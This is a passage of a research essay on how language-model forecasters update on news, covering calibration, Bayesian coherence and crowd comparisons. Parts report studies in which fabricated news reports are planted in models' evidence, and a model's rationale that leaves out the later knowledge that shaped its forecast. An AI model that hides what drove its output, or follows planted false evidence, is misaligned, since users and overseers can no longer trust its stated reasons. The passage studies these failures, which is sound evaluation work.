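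This is a firmer case of unreported influence than most of the 107, because it rests on a large difference in accuracy rather than a small shift in one forecast. It is also a special case, because the instruction ruled out later knowledge and any mention of it would have revealed a violation, whereas nothing discouraged Eternis-Forecaster from citing an article in its prompt. The proportion of influences that a forecaster reports probably depends a good deal on whether the prompt makes them acceptable to report.

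### What newer models give as their reason

*One Fabrication Is Enough* includes an audit of rationales from Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash. The models forecast stock returns from five news passages, the first of which was a false report. A language model then judged whether each forecast rested on the reported event and whether its rationale expressed doubt that the event was real. For forecasters that retrieved evidence once, 95% of the rationales based the forecast on the event and about 6% expressed doubt that it was real.

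The judge accepted the event as a basis for the forecast if the rationale gave it as a reason, even alongside others. The rationales were only two or three sentences long, so a forecaster that used the false report had little room to obscure it or add a caveat. These models therefore resemble Eternis-Forecaster in naming the false evidence they followed.

A forecast can still cite evidence without depending on it. The false report changed the decision (up, down or no call) in 60% of the same forecasts. In at least 35% of the forecasts, therefore, the model cited the event but made the same decision it would have made without it. In some of these, the report probably did influence the size of the forecast, for example by increasing a predicted rise from 1% to 3%. In others, the model may have used the report to justify what it already expected. The audit cannot distinguish between these two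 kinds of cases.

Some changed decisions are only noise. On stock questions, genuine articles in the same position changed 22% of decisions, compared with 64% for the false reports, and moved the typical forecast by 0.2 percentage points of return, compared with 1.0. But rerunning a forecaster that retrieves once, with no new article, changed 18% of decisions. The rerun's questions and sampling were not identical, but much of the 22% could be noise. The effect of genuine articles is clearer on prediction-market questions, where they changed 17% of decisions, compared with 7% when the added article never reached the model.

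The genuine articles came from the same weeks of news but addressed each question less directly than the false reports did, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of falsity from that of relevance. The audit of rationales also lacks a matching control, which would require running the same judge on rationales from the genuine-article condition. This would show whether forecasters cited a genuine article first nearly as often as they cited the false report, while changing far fewer decisions. If they did, a citation would be weak evidence of what determined the forecast.

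### Doubts that the number ignores

Four models were shown each passage separately and asked whether it was fabricated. They flagged 98% of the false reports but also 46% of the genuine passages, so their answers were not much use for telling the two apart. But when told that exactly one of five passages was false, they picked the right one 94% of the time. The models therefore had some ability to detect which report looked wrong, but their forecast rationales seldom reflected it.

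When forecasters received two false reports pointing in opposite directions on 41 stock questions, 83% of their rationales mentioned the conflict, compared with 11% when there was only one false report. None of the 614 rationales hedged on the direction of the stock, although "flat" was an allowed answer. The share of forecasts that were too small for a user to act on was 68% with no false report, 30% with one, and 31% with two opposed reports. Forecasters that mentioned the conflict were as likely to give a decisive number as those that did not.

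A forecaster that believes both reports can reasonably give a decisive forecast if it judges that one event matters more than the other. A rationale that weighs the two events may accurately describe how it decided. One way to test this is to swap the order of the reports, which should not affect their importance.

*One Fabrication Is Enough* gives an example with two invented reports about the chipmaker Texas Instruments, one of a large supply contract with Apple and one of an antitrust lawsuit. With the contract first, GLM-5.3 Flash predicted a five-day return of +4.0% and described the lawsuit as small relative to the company's value. With the lawsuit first, it predicted −6.5% and called the lawsuit the dominant evidence. Without either report, it predicted +0.6%. Each rationale mentions evidence that plausibly affected the forecast, but neither mentions the order of the reports. This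 example is extreme, and with one run of each version, the difference could be due to chance. Across all 41 questions, putting a report first raised the share of forecasts that followed it by about nine percentage points.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, describe a similar separation outside forecasting. They had models give advice on subjects such as health and finance while documents, some of them misleading, accumulated over a conversation. Models that acknowledged a contradiction in the documents did not then make safer recommendations. Prompts that encouraged acknowledgement made it far more common but did not reliably improve the advice. The models were small and old, the automated judges agreed poorly with people, and the word "however" alone accounted for 41–68% of detected acknowledgements. A smaller set of human ratings supports the general pattern,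 but the exact rates deserve little weight.

Sometimes a forecasting system's design prevents a stated doubt from affecting the forecast. The audit included a reconstruction of the AIA Forecaster, in which ten agents forecast separately and a supervisor reviews their work. In 29% of the runs with a false report, the supervisor's rationale noted that the event came from a single source or was missing from other coverage. But the system uses the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor is highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. In the rest, it reported a number based on the average of the ten agents' forecasts. Someone reading the supervisor's rationale beside that number could wrongly assume that the number reflected the supervisor's doubt.

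A rationale can therefore cite the evidence that drove the forecast and still mislead a reader about how cautious the forecast is. Deleting that evidence would not reveal the problem, because the forecast would move as the rationale implies. The experimenter has to edit the stated reason for doubt instead. Suppose the rationale for the 0.70 forecast adds that the statistics office may revise the inflation figure. The experimenter can change the documents so that the figure is final, which ought to raise the forecast at least slightly. If the forecast stays at 0.70 over enough runs to detect a small rise, the warning about revisions probably did not affect it.

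## Whether forecasts move in the right direction and by the right amount

A forecast can respond to an edited fact but move in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount. If the documents now report that inflation rose, few people would dispute that the forecast of a June rate cut should fall from 0.70. How far it should fall is harder to settle, because people have to agree on a likelihood ratio and not just on which outcome the fact favours. The invented forecaster drops to 0.35. A forecaster who thinks the bank cares mainly about unemployment might reasonably stop at 0.60, and one who thinks the bank never cuts while inflation is rising might go to 0.05.

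It isn't always clear which way a fact should move a forecast. The resignation of a central bank's governor might make a rate cut more or less likely, depending on who takes over. An experimenter should therefore write down the expected direction before seeing any results, and leave out facts if informed people disagree about the direction.

Noise can also reverse the sign of a small update. Suppose deleting a fact lowers a forecast by 0.05 on average, and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the experimenter runs each prompt once, the forecast will rise instead of falling about 36% of the time.

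### Standards for the size of an update

A crowd of human forecasters is a convenient standard because it reacts to real news as it appears. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compare models with the crowd on Metaculus. They have good reason to prefer the crowd to the eventual outcome, because scoring against the outcome can favour overreaction. Suppose a rumour about the release of GPT-6 moves the crowd from 0.55 to 0.70. If the release happens, a model that jumped to 1.00 will look better than the crowd, even though a rumour did not justify certainty.

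This objection applies to a single outcome but not to many, because a forecaster that often jumps to 1.00 on rumours will often be wrong. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) judged models' updates against many outcomes. They showed models the results of published biology experiments one at a time, and after each result asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. They grouped the updates by size and compared each group with updates of almost zero from similar starting points. If a model doubles the odds of the hypotheses in one group, those hypotheses should have twice the odds of being true as the ones it barely updated.

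Human annotators can more easily judge which direction a forecast should move than how far. The everyday statements that Jhang used come from a dataset in which people wrote additions meant to strengthen or weaken a conclusion. Other people identified the intended direction 83.6% of the time. Jhang also describes an earlier project in which people compared pairs instead of giving probabilities, because it was hard to get them to agree on probabilities.

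An experimenter who builds an artificial problem can calculate the right answer exactly. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gives models a series of flips from a coin whose bias they don't know. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability that the next flip is heads, after n heads in t flips, is (1 + n)/(2 + t). After six heads in eight flips, it is 7/10, or 0.70. But coin flips leave out the hardest part of forecasting the news, which is deciding how much a report should change the forecast.

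Editing a fact in the evidence leaves fewer ways to judge the resulting forecast. If the documents are edited to say that inflation rose when it actually fell, the central bank's real decision cannot show whether a forecast based on them was right. There is also no crowd forecast for the edited version unless the experimenter recruits a crowd to make one. Outcomes and crowd forecasts can therefore test how a forecaster handles real news, but an experimenter who reverses a fact can usually check only whether the forecast moved in the right direction, or whether it changed as the forecaster had said it would.

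### Comparing models with the Metaculus crowd

EvolveCast, a test by Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, contains 1,613 pairs, each with a question and a news item. The pairs cover 203 yes-or-no questions that each had at least 100 human forecasts. To find news that might have changed those forecasts, the researchers looked for new comments on each question, searched Google for articles from the preceding week, and kept the article most similar to the comment. They read 20 of the pairs and judged 90% of the articles relevant.

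The researchers had each model forecast twice. They first gave it only the question and its opening date, and in a separate run they gave it the article's date, title and headline. The model rated its confidence as a whole number from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. They compared the change in the model's confidence with the change in the crowd's forecast between the same two dates. The models were three small DeepSeek reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the Qwen and Llama models from the same families without the reasoning training.

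To measure agreement on direction, the researchers classed each forecast's movement as up, down or still and counted how often the model and the crowd matched. They measured agreement on size by the squared difference between the two changes. If the crowd's forecast rises by 0.10 and the model's by 0.04, the squared difference is 0.0036. They also calculated how much the squared difference between the two forecasts themselves grew after the news.

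| Model | Agreement on direction | Squared error in size | Increase in squared distance from the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 0.35 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.26 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 0.34 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.027 | 0.024 |

Choosing among the three directions at random would match the crowd a third of the time, so only two of the models did better than guessing, and only slightly. Another measure of the size of the changes, which divides each change by the average of the forecasts before and after, ranked the models in almost the same order. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos conclude that models tend to update too little, and suggest that what a model learned in training outweighs a short piece of news in its prompt.

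### Whether those models moved too little

The errors in size don't show whether a model moved too little or too much. If the crowd's forecast rises by 0.10, a model that doesn't change its forecast and a model that raises its forecast by 0.20 both have a squared error of 0.01. Jhang points out that EvolveCast's main results include no direct comparison of how far the models moved with how far the crowd moved.

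The growing distance from the crowd adds little. A model's distance from the crowd after the news is its earlier distance plus the difference between the two updates. Squaring this gives

increase in squared distance = squared error in size + 2 × earlier distance × difference between the updates,

averaged over all the pairs. For every model in the table, the increase is within 0.003 of the squared error, so the last column mostly repeats the one before it.

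The crowd had also seen more than the models. The change in its forecast was measured from the day a question opened to the day of the article, so it reflected everything that happened in between, while the model in the main experiment saw one headline. A model that gave this headline the right weight could still move much less than the crowd, or in the opposite direction if the headline ran against the general trend. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos partly addressed this by giving the reasoning models all the matched headlines in order. Agreement on direction fell from 0.35 to 0.32 for the 7B model and from 0.34 to 0.30 for the 8B model, so a lack of headlines was not the main problem. But those headlines were only a fraction of what the crowd could read.

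The ten-point scale hid small updates. A model whose probability rises from 0.66 to 0.74 will probably answer 7 both times. Yet the researchers counted even the smallest change in the crowd's forecast as a move. If the crowd rose from 0.70 to 0.71 and the model answered 7 twice, they recorded a disagreement. They also tried a measure without the ten steps, based on the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. Agreement was no better, at 0.21 to 0.34. As they describe it, this measure captures the model's certainty in whichever answer it gave, so a switch from a confident no to a confident yes could appear as no change.

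A further difficulty is that the researchers transformed the crowd's probability P before comparing it with the model's confidence. They used

h = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = log₂(2P).

The table shows what this does to three rises of 0.15.

| Rise in the crowd's probability | Rise after the transformation | Rise in log-odds | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.21 | 1.56 | 4.75 |
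| 0.55 to 0.70 | 0.53 to 0.62 | 0.65 | 1.91 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.66 to 0.72 | 1.56 | 4.75 |

The rises from 0.05 and 0.80 require equally strong evidence, because each is the mirror image of the other when the forecast is restated for the opposite event. The rise from 0.55 requires much less. The transformation does not preserve these relationships, and it shrinks the rise from 0.80 more than any other in the table.

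The transformation can't be the reason the models looked cautious, because it makes the crowd's moves smaller when the probability is above about one third. But it makes errors in the size of the models' moves hard to interpret. A model that copied the crowd exactly from 0.55 to 0.70 would appear to have moved almost twice as far as the crowd. When the crowd is certain that an event will happen, its transformed forecast is only 0.73.

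The definition of P may also have affected the directions. The paper defines P as the probability the crowd gave to the correct outcome, whereas the model outputs its confidence in a yes. If the researchers applied this definition literally, a model that moved with the crowd would appear to have moved against it on every question that resolved no.

Some of EvolveCast's results don't fit the picture of cautious models. When the reasoning models gave a confidence before and after the news, it often changed while the crowd's forecast did not. The researchers also asked the models directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all ("still"). Agreement rose to nearly 0.49 for the Llama-based reasoning model, which the researchers take as proof that the headlines contained useful information. Asked this way, the two larger reasoning models favoured "still", but the smallest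 often answered "up" when the crowd had not moved, and the researchers describe it as prone to over-reaction. The improvement may partly reflect how often "still" was the right answer. Precision, the share of each kind of answer that was correct, averaged 0.46 with the direct question and 0.47 without it.

EvolveCast therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that these small models followed the crowd poorly. Newer models do gain from new evidence. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast the same 230 events at successive dates, using only news published by each date. When the models could search for news, their average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, and the largest gains came where the models recorded more new evidence. Without the search tools, their scores stayed flat. Most of these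 events had more than two possible outcomes, so the scores are not comparable with those for yes-or-no forecasts. Every model still did worse than the market, which scored 0.498, while the best model scored 0.546. A model can trail the market because its updates are too small, too large or in the wrong direction, and average scores don't distinguish between these causes.

### Pairs of statements with a known direction

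Jhang controlled which way the evidence pointed but gave up any standard for how strong it was. Each of 240 items begins with a caption describing an everyday scene and a statement that may be true of it. One added sentence makes the statement more likely, and another makes it less likely. In Jhang's example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should weaken that conclusion.

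The measure is half the gap between the two resulting probabilities. Jhang tested 15 configurations of 13 models, including current ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Every configuration's forecasts moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. The average was 25.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 22.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The averages hide many failures on individual items. GPT-6.1 Sol's forecasts moved in the right direction 83% of the time and in the wrong direction 9%, and otherwise stayed the same. Forecasts from OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter open model, moved in the right direction only 55% of the time. Some of these failures were noise. When Jhang repeated a prompt, the answers differed by an average of 2.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 7.7 for OLMo-2, so a single pair of answers from a small model is weak evidence. A few of the labels may also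 be wrong. Jhang judged 20 additions without seeing their labels and agreed with the labels on 17, thought two made no difference, and thought one pointed the other way.

Jhang then introduced the new information with "Here is something else you learned" in half of the prompts and "Someone said that" in the other half. The second wording reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. Jhang could not establish any reduction for the other two, GPT-OSS-120B and a small Qwen model. Most models therefore give hearsay less weight than information presented as fact, as a careful forecaster would.

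How much less a forecast should move on a speaker's claim than on an established fact depends on how often the speaker is right. In the rate-cut example, a forecaster with no inflation news gives 0.55, and one who knows that inflation fell gives 0.70. If the news comes from someone who is right 80% of the time, whichever way inflation went, Bayes' rule gives 0.64. If that person is right only half the time, the forecast should stay at 0.55. GPT-6.1 Sol's forecasts moved about a fifth less, which in this example would be correct for a speaker who is right about 90% of the time. Jhang's prompts give no information about the speaker, so no particular reduction is correct.

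The change of wording also made movements in the wrong direction more common in the seven configurations where Jhang reports them. They rose from 9% to 12% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16% to 22% for OLMo-2. Discounting alone should make an update smaller, not reverse it. Noise may account for some reversals, since it can more easily reverse a smaller update, but a model might also treat the words "someone said" as a hint that the information is false.

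Jhang does not claim that any model moved too much or too little, because the dataset labels only direction. The items are also much simpler than forecasts. Each added sentence was written to affect one conclusion about one scene, whereas a news article may contain several facts that point in different directions.

### Forecasts near 0 and 1

A forecast that starts at 1.00 cannot rise, which is called a ceiling effect, and one that starts at 0 cannot fall, which is called a floor effect. Rounding extends both effects to forecasts near 1 and 0. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.9 should raise a forecast from 0.99 to 0.9947, but a forecaster that answers in whole percentages may well write 99% both times.

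Such forecasts are common. When Jhang asked for a single probability, 25% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers and 42% of OLMo-2's were at most 5% or at least 95%. Asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them reduced these shares to 14% and 5%. GPT-6.1 Sol's movement in the right direction fell only slightly, from 25.3 to 22.8 points, while OLMo-2's fell from 20.0 to 6.3. Almost none of OLMo-2's answers stayed unchanged, but the share that moved in the wrong direction rose from about 16% to 40%, so for that model the five estimates mostly replaced hidden updates with unreliable ones.

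A forecast of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so researchers usually replace it with a number just below 1 before converting. The number they choose can determine the result. A rise from 0.90 to 1.00 counts as 2.4 in log-odds if they replace 1.00 with 0.99, and as 4.7 if they use 0.999. It is better to choose facts and questions for which the forecast starts well away from 0 and 1, or to edit the evidence in the direction that leaves the forecast room to move.

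A forecaster can also look biased when its forecast has more room to move in one direction than the other. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, altered breathing-related measurements in the records of intensive-care patients and asked Qwen3-8B for the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Slightly worse measurements raised the estimated risk by 16 percentage points on average, and slightly better ones lowered it by 12. Strongly worse measurements raised it by 45 points, and strongly better ones lowered it by 26. But a risk that starts at 20% can rise by 80 points and fall by only 20. When Zeng and Zhang divided each change by the room available, slightly better measurements had a slightly larger effect than slightly worse ones, while strongly worse measurements still had a larger effect than strongly better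 ones.

This correction and log-odds can give different answers about whether two responses are equal. From 0.20, a rise to 0.60 and a fall to 0.10 each use half of the available room, but the rise is 1.79 in log-odds and the fall only 0.81. Because Bayes' rule adds evidence in log-odds, log-odds are the better choice for testing whether a forecaster gave good and bad news the weight they deserved.

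### The same articles from different publishers

An experimenter who doesn't know how large an update should be can still vary something that ought to change its size. For each of 500 questions, Lu and Zhang gave a forecaster built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model five articles supporting a yes, and changed only the publisher's name. The average forecast rose by 0.215 when the articles were attributed to major wire services, by 0.212 for obscure websites, and by 0.214 for the most common outlets in the news collection.

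The noise floor of 0.06 was enough to move 12% of individual forecasts across 0.5, but the noise mostly cancels in an average over 500 questions. Adding five neutral articles instead of supporting ones raised this forecaster's average by 0.036, so the content of the supporting articles accounts for about 0.18 of the rise.

The equal rises of 0.21 do not alone establish over-reaction, because that rise could have been too large for an obscure website or too small for a wire service. The forecaster may also have had no chance to use the publisher label, because it rates articles for relevance and summarises them as bullet points before forecasting, and those summaries may have left out the publisher. For Jhang's models, the words "someone said" were in the same prompt that asked for the probability, which may partly explain why most of them gave hearsay less weight.

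The forecaster's response to genuine news shows more clearly that it over-reacts. Only 15% of the events happened, but its average forecast was 0.33 without any articles and 0.49 with articles from the collection. Its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. The articles made it slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, so it extracted some information from them but responded far too strongly. Lu and Zhang suggest that it treats any evidence on the topic as strong. Even neutral articles pushed forecasts up, so some of the rise probably came from the number of articles rather than their content.

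Lu and Zhang tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Newer models distinguish more between articles, at least by content. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, genuine articles changed forecasts about a third as often as false ones in the same position.

### How over-reaction and under-reaction can both be true

A forecaster that gives all evidence similar weight will over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence. Suppose it gives every news report a likelihood ratio of 2, so that a forecast of 0.50 always rises to 0.67. If a rumour should have a ratio of 1.2, the correct forecast is 0.55 and the forecaster has over-reacted. If an official announcement should have a ratio of 6, the correct forecast is 0.86 and it has under-reacted. A study that used mostly rumours and one that used mostly announcements would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same forecaster.

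Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found much the same pattern in people, who reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. They attribute this to people perceiving the strength of evidence imprecisely. This is a problem for any test that uses a human crowd as its standard. Most single headlines are weak evidence about an event months away, and if the crowd overreacts to them, a model that responds correctly will look too cautious.

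In Samanta and colleagues' coin experiment, the forecasts of seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters usually moved in the right direction. The smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' frequently moved too far towards 0 or 1. The prompt may explain part of the excess, because it told the models to predict the next flip, and the researchers measured the probability each model gave its choice. A model that estimates a 75% chance of heads should choose heads every time if it is picking the likelier answer, which would push the measured probability above 75%.

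Igoe and colleagues provide the best evidence on the size of updates in recent models, because they compared the updates with outcomes. They summarise each model's updates by a slope, which is 1 if the updates are the right size and below 1 if they are too large. Qwen3 had a slope of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large in log-odds. For example, when it raised a probability from 0.50 to 0.91, which multiplies the odds by ten, a rise to about 0.57 would have matched the outcomes, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.35. Every other model had a slope below 1, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The highest slope was 0.89, for a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained on this task, the only model for which they could not rule out a slope of 1.

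On average, the models updated in the right direction, raising their probabilities after supporting results and lowering them after contrary ones. A good Brier score doesn't guarantee updates of the right size, however. One trained version had the best Brier score, 0.177, but a slope of 0.41.

Noise probably explains part of the over-reaction. A random jump in a forecast makes the update larger but is unrelated to whether the hypothesis is true, so it lowers the slope. If half the variation in a model's updates were random, its slope would be about 0.5 even if it gave every result the right weight on average. The same noise would reduce agreement with a crowd in a test like EvolveCast and make the model appear not to follow the news. Averaging several runs before calculating each update would show how much of each error remains.

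A model can also overreact more to evidence against its answer than to evidence for it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compared a model's changes in confidence with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The model's confidence changed 2.58 times as much as the ideal reasoner's after advice that contradicted its earlier answer, but only 1.095 times as much after supporting advice. Seeing its own earlier answer also made the model more confident in that answer, so an experimenter could find it resistant to advice or easily swayed depending on what the prompt included.

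The size of an update can also depend on how much evidence came before it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B's updates in repeated games began at about the right size and became too small as the game went on. A forecaster that has read fifty articles about the central bank may therefore respond too little to the fifty-first, even if it would have responded correctly had it read that article first.

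For current models, the evidence of over-reaction is stronger than EvolveCast's evidence of under-reaction. But the evidence of over-reaction comes from structured summaries of biology experiments, and models may weigh news reports differently. Tests that compare a model's updates with its own probabilities have also found both errors. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that every model it tested updated too little, while *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that every model over-reacted to new data.

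## Whether updates match what the forecaster said in advance

A forecaster's earlier answers can serve as the standard for judging its updates. Before an inflation figure comes out, an experimenter asks the forecaster how likely inflation is to fall, how likely a June rate cut is if it falls, and how likely a cut is if it rises. Once the figure is out, the forecast for a cut should move to the probability the forecaster gave for that case. People can agree on this standard even if they disagree about how much inflation matters to the central bank. EvolveCast compared updates with a crowd's reaction, but this test doesn't need one.

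The answers also have to fit together before any news arrives. If inflation can only fall or rise,

F(cut) = F(cut | fall) × F(fall) + F(cut | rise) × (1 − F(fall)).

This is the ExpEvidence rule from Paleka and colleagues' list of checks. Editing the documents gives three of the four numbers the rule needs, which for the invented forecaster are 0.70 after a fall in inflation, 0.35 after a rise and 0.55 without the figure. The fourth is the probability the forecaster gives to a fall, which the experimenter can ask for. The three forecasts are consistent only if that probability is about 0.57. If the forecaster says 0.90, its forecast without the figure should have been 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.665, so 0.55 is too low by 0.115. A forecast without the figure that was above 0.70 or below 0.35 would be inconsistent whatever probability the forecaster gave.

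The identity also affects how we should interpret a deletion test. A forecaster that thought a fall in inflation was 90% likely should lower its forecast by only 0.035 when it isn't told about the fall, but by 0.35 when it is told that inflation rose instead. So a fact can be the main reason for a forecast even if deleting it barely changes the forecast, because the forecaster would have expected it anyway.

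A mismatch does not show which of the four numbers is wrong. In Potash's puzzles, which have known answers, DeepSeek V4-Pro's large mismatches came mainly from errors in the probabilities it gave to the possible explanations, which correspond to F(fall) here. Those probabilities were off by 1.06 in log-odds on average, compared with 0.63 for its conditional probabilities. Random variation between runs can also produce a mismatch. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.10, the mismatch computed from one run of each question has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a gap of 0.115 is weak evidence of a real mismatch unless the experimenter averages many runs.

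The conditional question must also describe the specific evidence that the forecaster will later see. "Inflation falls" covers drops of both 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points, so a forecaster that gives a probability of 0.70 if inflation falls can reasonably move to 0.80 after a large drop.

### Deleting a report is not the same as not knowing

A forecaster whose documents lack the inflation figure may still learn something from its absence. Suppose it initially gives a fall in inflation a probability of 0.57, and believes that news reports would omit a fall 20% of the time but a rise only 5% of the time, since rises make headlines. The missing figure is then evidence of a fall. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fall rises to 0.84, and the forecast for a cut should be 0.64. An experimenter who expected a forecast of 0.55 would wrongly record an error.

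The inflation figure may also have been in the model's training data. If so, the model may assign a probability close to 1 to a fall in inflation, and its forecast will stay near 0.70 whatever the experimenter deletes. An experimenter who asks about a rise is then asking the model to assume something to which it assigns almost no probability. The model could interpret this as a question about how the bank would have behaved in a different economy, or about what to think if the reports of a fall were mistaken, and the answers may differ.

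Part of the remedy is to ask all four questions with the same incomplete documents. The identity holds for any one state of information, so whatever the forecaster remembers or infers from what the documents leave out should affect all four answers. A forecaster that gives 0.84 for a fall and 0.64 for a cut passes if its conditional forecasts are still 0.70 and 0.35. But this doesn't remove what the forecaster already knows about the outcome. To rule out that knowledge, the experimenter has to choose a figure that nobody has published yet, record the conditional forecasts, and wait for the figure to come out.

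### Reputational bets

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran this test on people. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on nearly twenty years of predictions by political experts, and one chapter covers what he called reputational bets. An expert states how likely an outcome is if their view of the world is right, how likely it is if that view is wrong, and how confident they are in the view. Once the outcome is known, Bayes' rule gives how confident they should now be in that view.

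Suppose an economist is 80% sure that the central bank responds mainly to inflation. She puts the probability of a June rate cut at 0.90 if she is right and 0.30 if she is wrong. If the bank does not cut, the odds on her view should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.10/0.70 = 0.57, and her confidence from 80% to 36%. If it does cut, her confidence should rise to 92%.

Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who apply one big idea everywhere, from foxes, who piece together many smaller ones and distrust grand theories. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that after a failed forecast, hedgehogs made 19% of the change that Bayes' rule prescribed and foxes made 59%. After a successful forecast, hedgehogs made 80% and foxes 60%.

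| Outcome | Confidence by Bayes' rule | If she updates like a fox | If she updates like a hedgehog |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank does not cut | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| The bank cuts | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Foxes updated too little in both directions, by about the same proportion. Hedgehogs' updates were lopsided, which is worse. By the economist's own numbers, the probability of a cut is 0.78, and her expected change in confidence should be zero. If she updates like a hedgehog, it is a gain of about 0.06, so before she knows what the bank will do, she can already expect to become surer of her view. Some hedgehogs became more confident after a failure, as Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* also reports.

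The experts had reasons for not updating. LeCompte lists seven:

- the test of the forecast was logically flawed
- an improbable outside shock intervened
- the outcome nearly happened
- the forecast was right but the timing was wrong
- politics is hopelessly unpredictable
- it was the right mistake to make, given the stakes
- it was just bad luck

Any of these defences can be true. If the bank's committee voted five to four against a cut, the economist has learned that the decision was close, and may be right to lose less confidence. Tetlock had already treated the rationality of such defences as an open question before *Expert Political Judgment*, in *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2012), the online edition of a chapter printed in 2002. But the experts used these defences selectively, which counts against them. Collins notes that experts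 often asked for credit for a near miss, but almost none would excuse a rival whose prediction had nearly come true. Experts also seldom considered, without prompting, how likely an outcome would be if they were wrong about the world, which they need to estimate to work out how much confidence to lose after a failed forecast.

Language models can write excuses for a wrong forecast as easily as experts can. An experimenter can limit this by asking beforehand what would count as a near miss and how much confidence the forecaster would keep after one.

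### Reading the likelihoods from the model

Tetlock had to ask his experts for their likelihoods. A researcher can compute them for an open language model, because the model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of a word, that might come next. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* does this with short made-up conversations. In one, the speaker has been discussing literature and names a favourite author, either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The evidence is a remark that the speaker prefers reading social observers.

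The researchers measured how probable the model found each name without the remark, how probable it found each name after the remark, and how probable it found the remark after each name. They ran these separately, multiplying together the probabilities of the tokens in each phrase. For two names c₁ and c₂ and a remark x, they then compared

expected update = log[P(x | c₁)/P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log[P(c₁ | x)/P(c₂ | x)] − log[P(c₁)/P(c₂)].

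Under Bayes' rule, the expected and observed updates are equal. In the rate-cut example, both are 0.65. The researchers compare names in pairs so that they don't have to list every author the speaker might have meant. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates over all the pairs, remarks and conversations.

The models came from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5), had at most about 15 billion parameters, and were trained only to predict text. On 6,460 comparisons, the coefficient ranged from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters to 0.74 for the largest Qwen model. The coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size, so larger models' updates were more consistent with their own likelihoods.

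A high coefficient does not mean that the updates were the right size, because a model that made every update a third as large as it should be would still score 1. The researchers therefore also fitted a line to the updates. Its slope was between about 0.3 and 0.5 for the models they tabulate, where 1 would be correct. They report this as under-reaction, but it may have less to do with belief than with phrasing. The probability of a remark depends on its wording as well as its meaning, and a phrase can be improbable after "Jane Austen" for reasons unrelated to her novels. These effects of wording add variation to the expected updates that the observed updates don't share, which flattens the slope. The slope was indeed lower where the remarks were less probable. I would not infer from the low slope that a model asked for a forecast in words will under-react to news.

 

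*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* applies the same coefficient to models playing games against opponents whose type they have to infer. The expected updates come from the game. If one type of opponent plays action A 80% of the time and the other 40%, each A should double the odds on the first type. The paper compares these updates with the beliefs that Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B stated, and with internal beliefs that probes read from their activations. In early rounds the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones, but both followed it less closely as play went on. The coefficient for internal beliefs fell below half its starting value by round 10 of the simplest games, and by turn 3 of a poker variant and a game about finding an impostor. Rounding near 0 and 1 may explain part of the decline for stated beliefs.

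### Updates that nobody should be able to predict

A coherent forecaster expects its future forecast to equal, on average, its current one. If its forecast is 0.55 and it expects a higher one next week, it should raise the forecast now. An economist who reads whatever happens as support for one big theory breaks this rule, because she can expect her confidence to rise. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts that follows the rule a martingale.

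He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn the property into a test that needs neither outcomes nor conditional forecasts. Over many questions, they fit the line

update = M × prior + constant,

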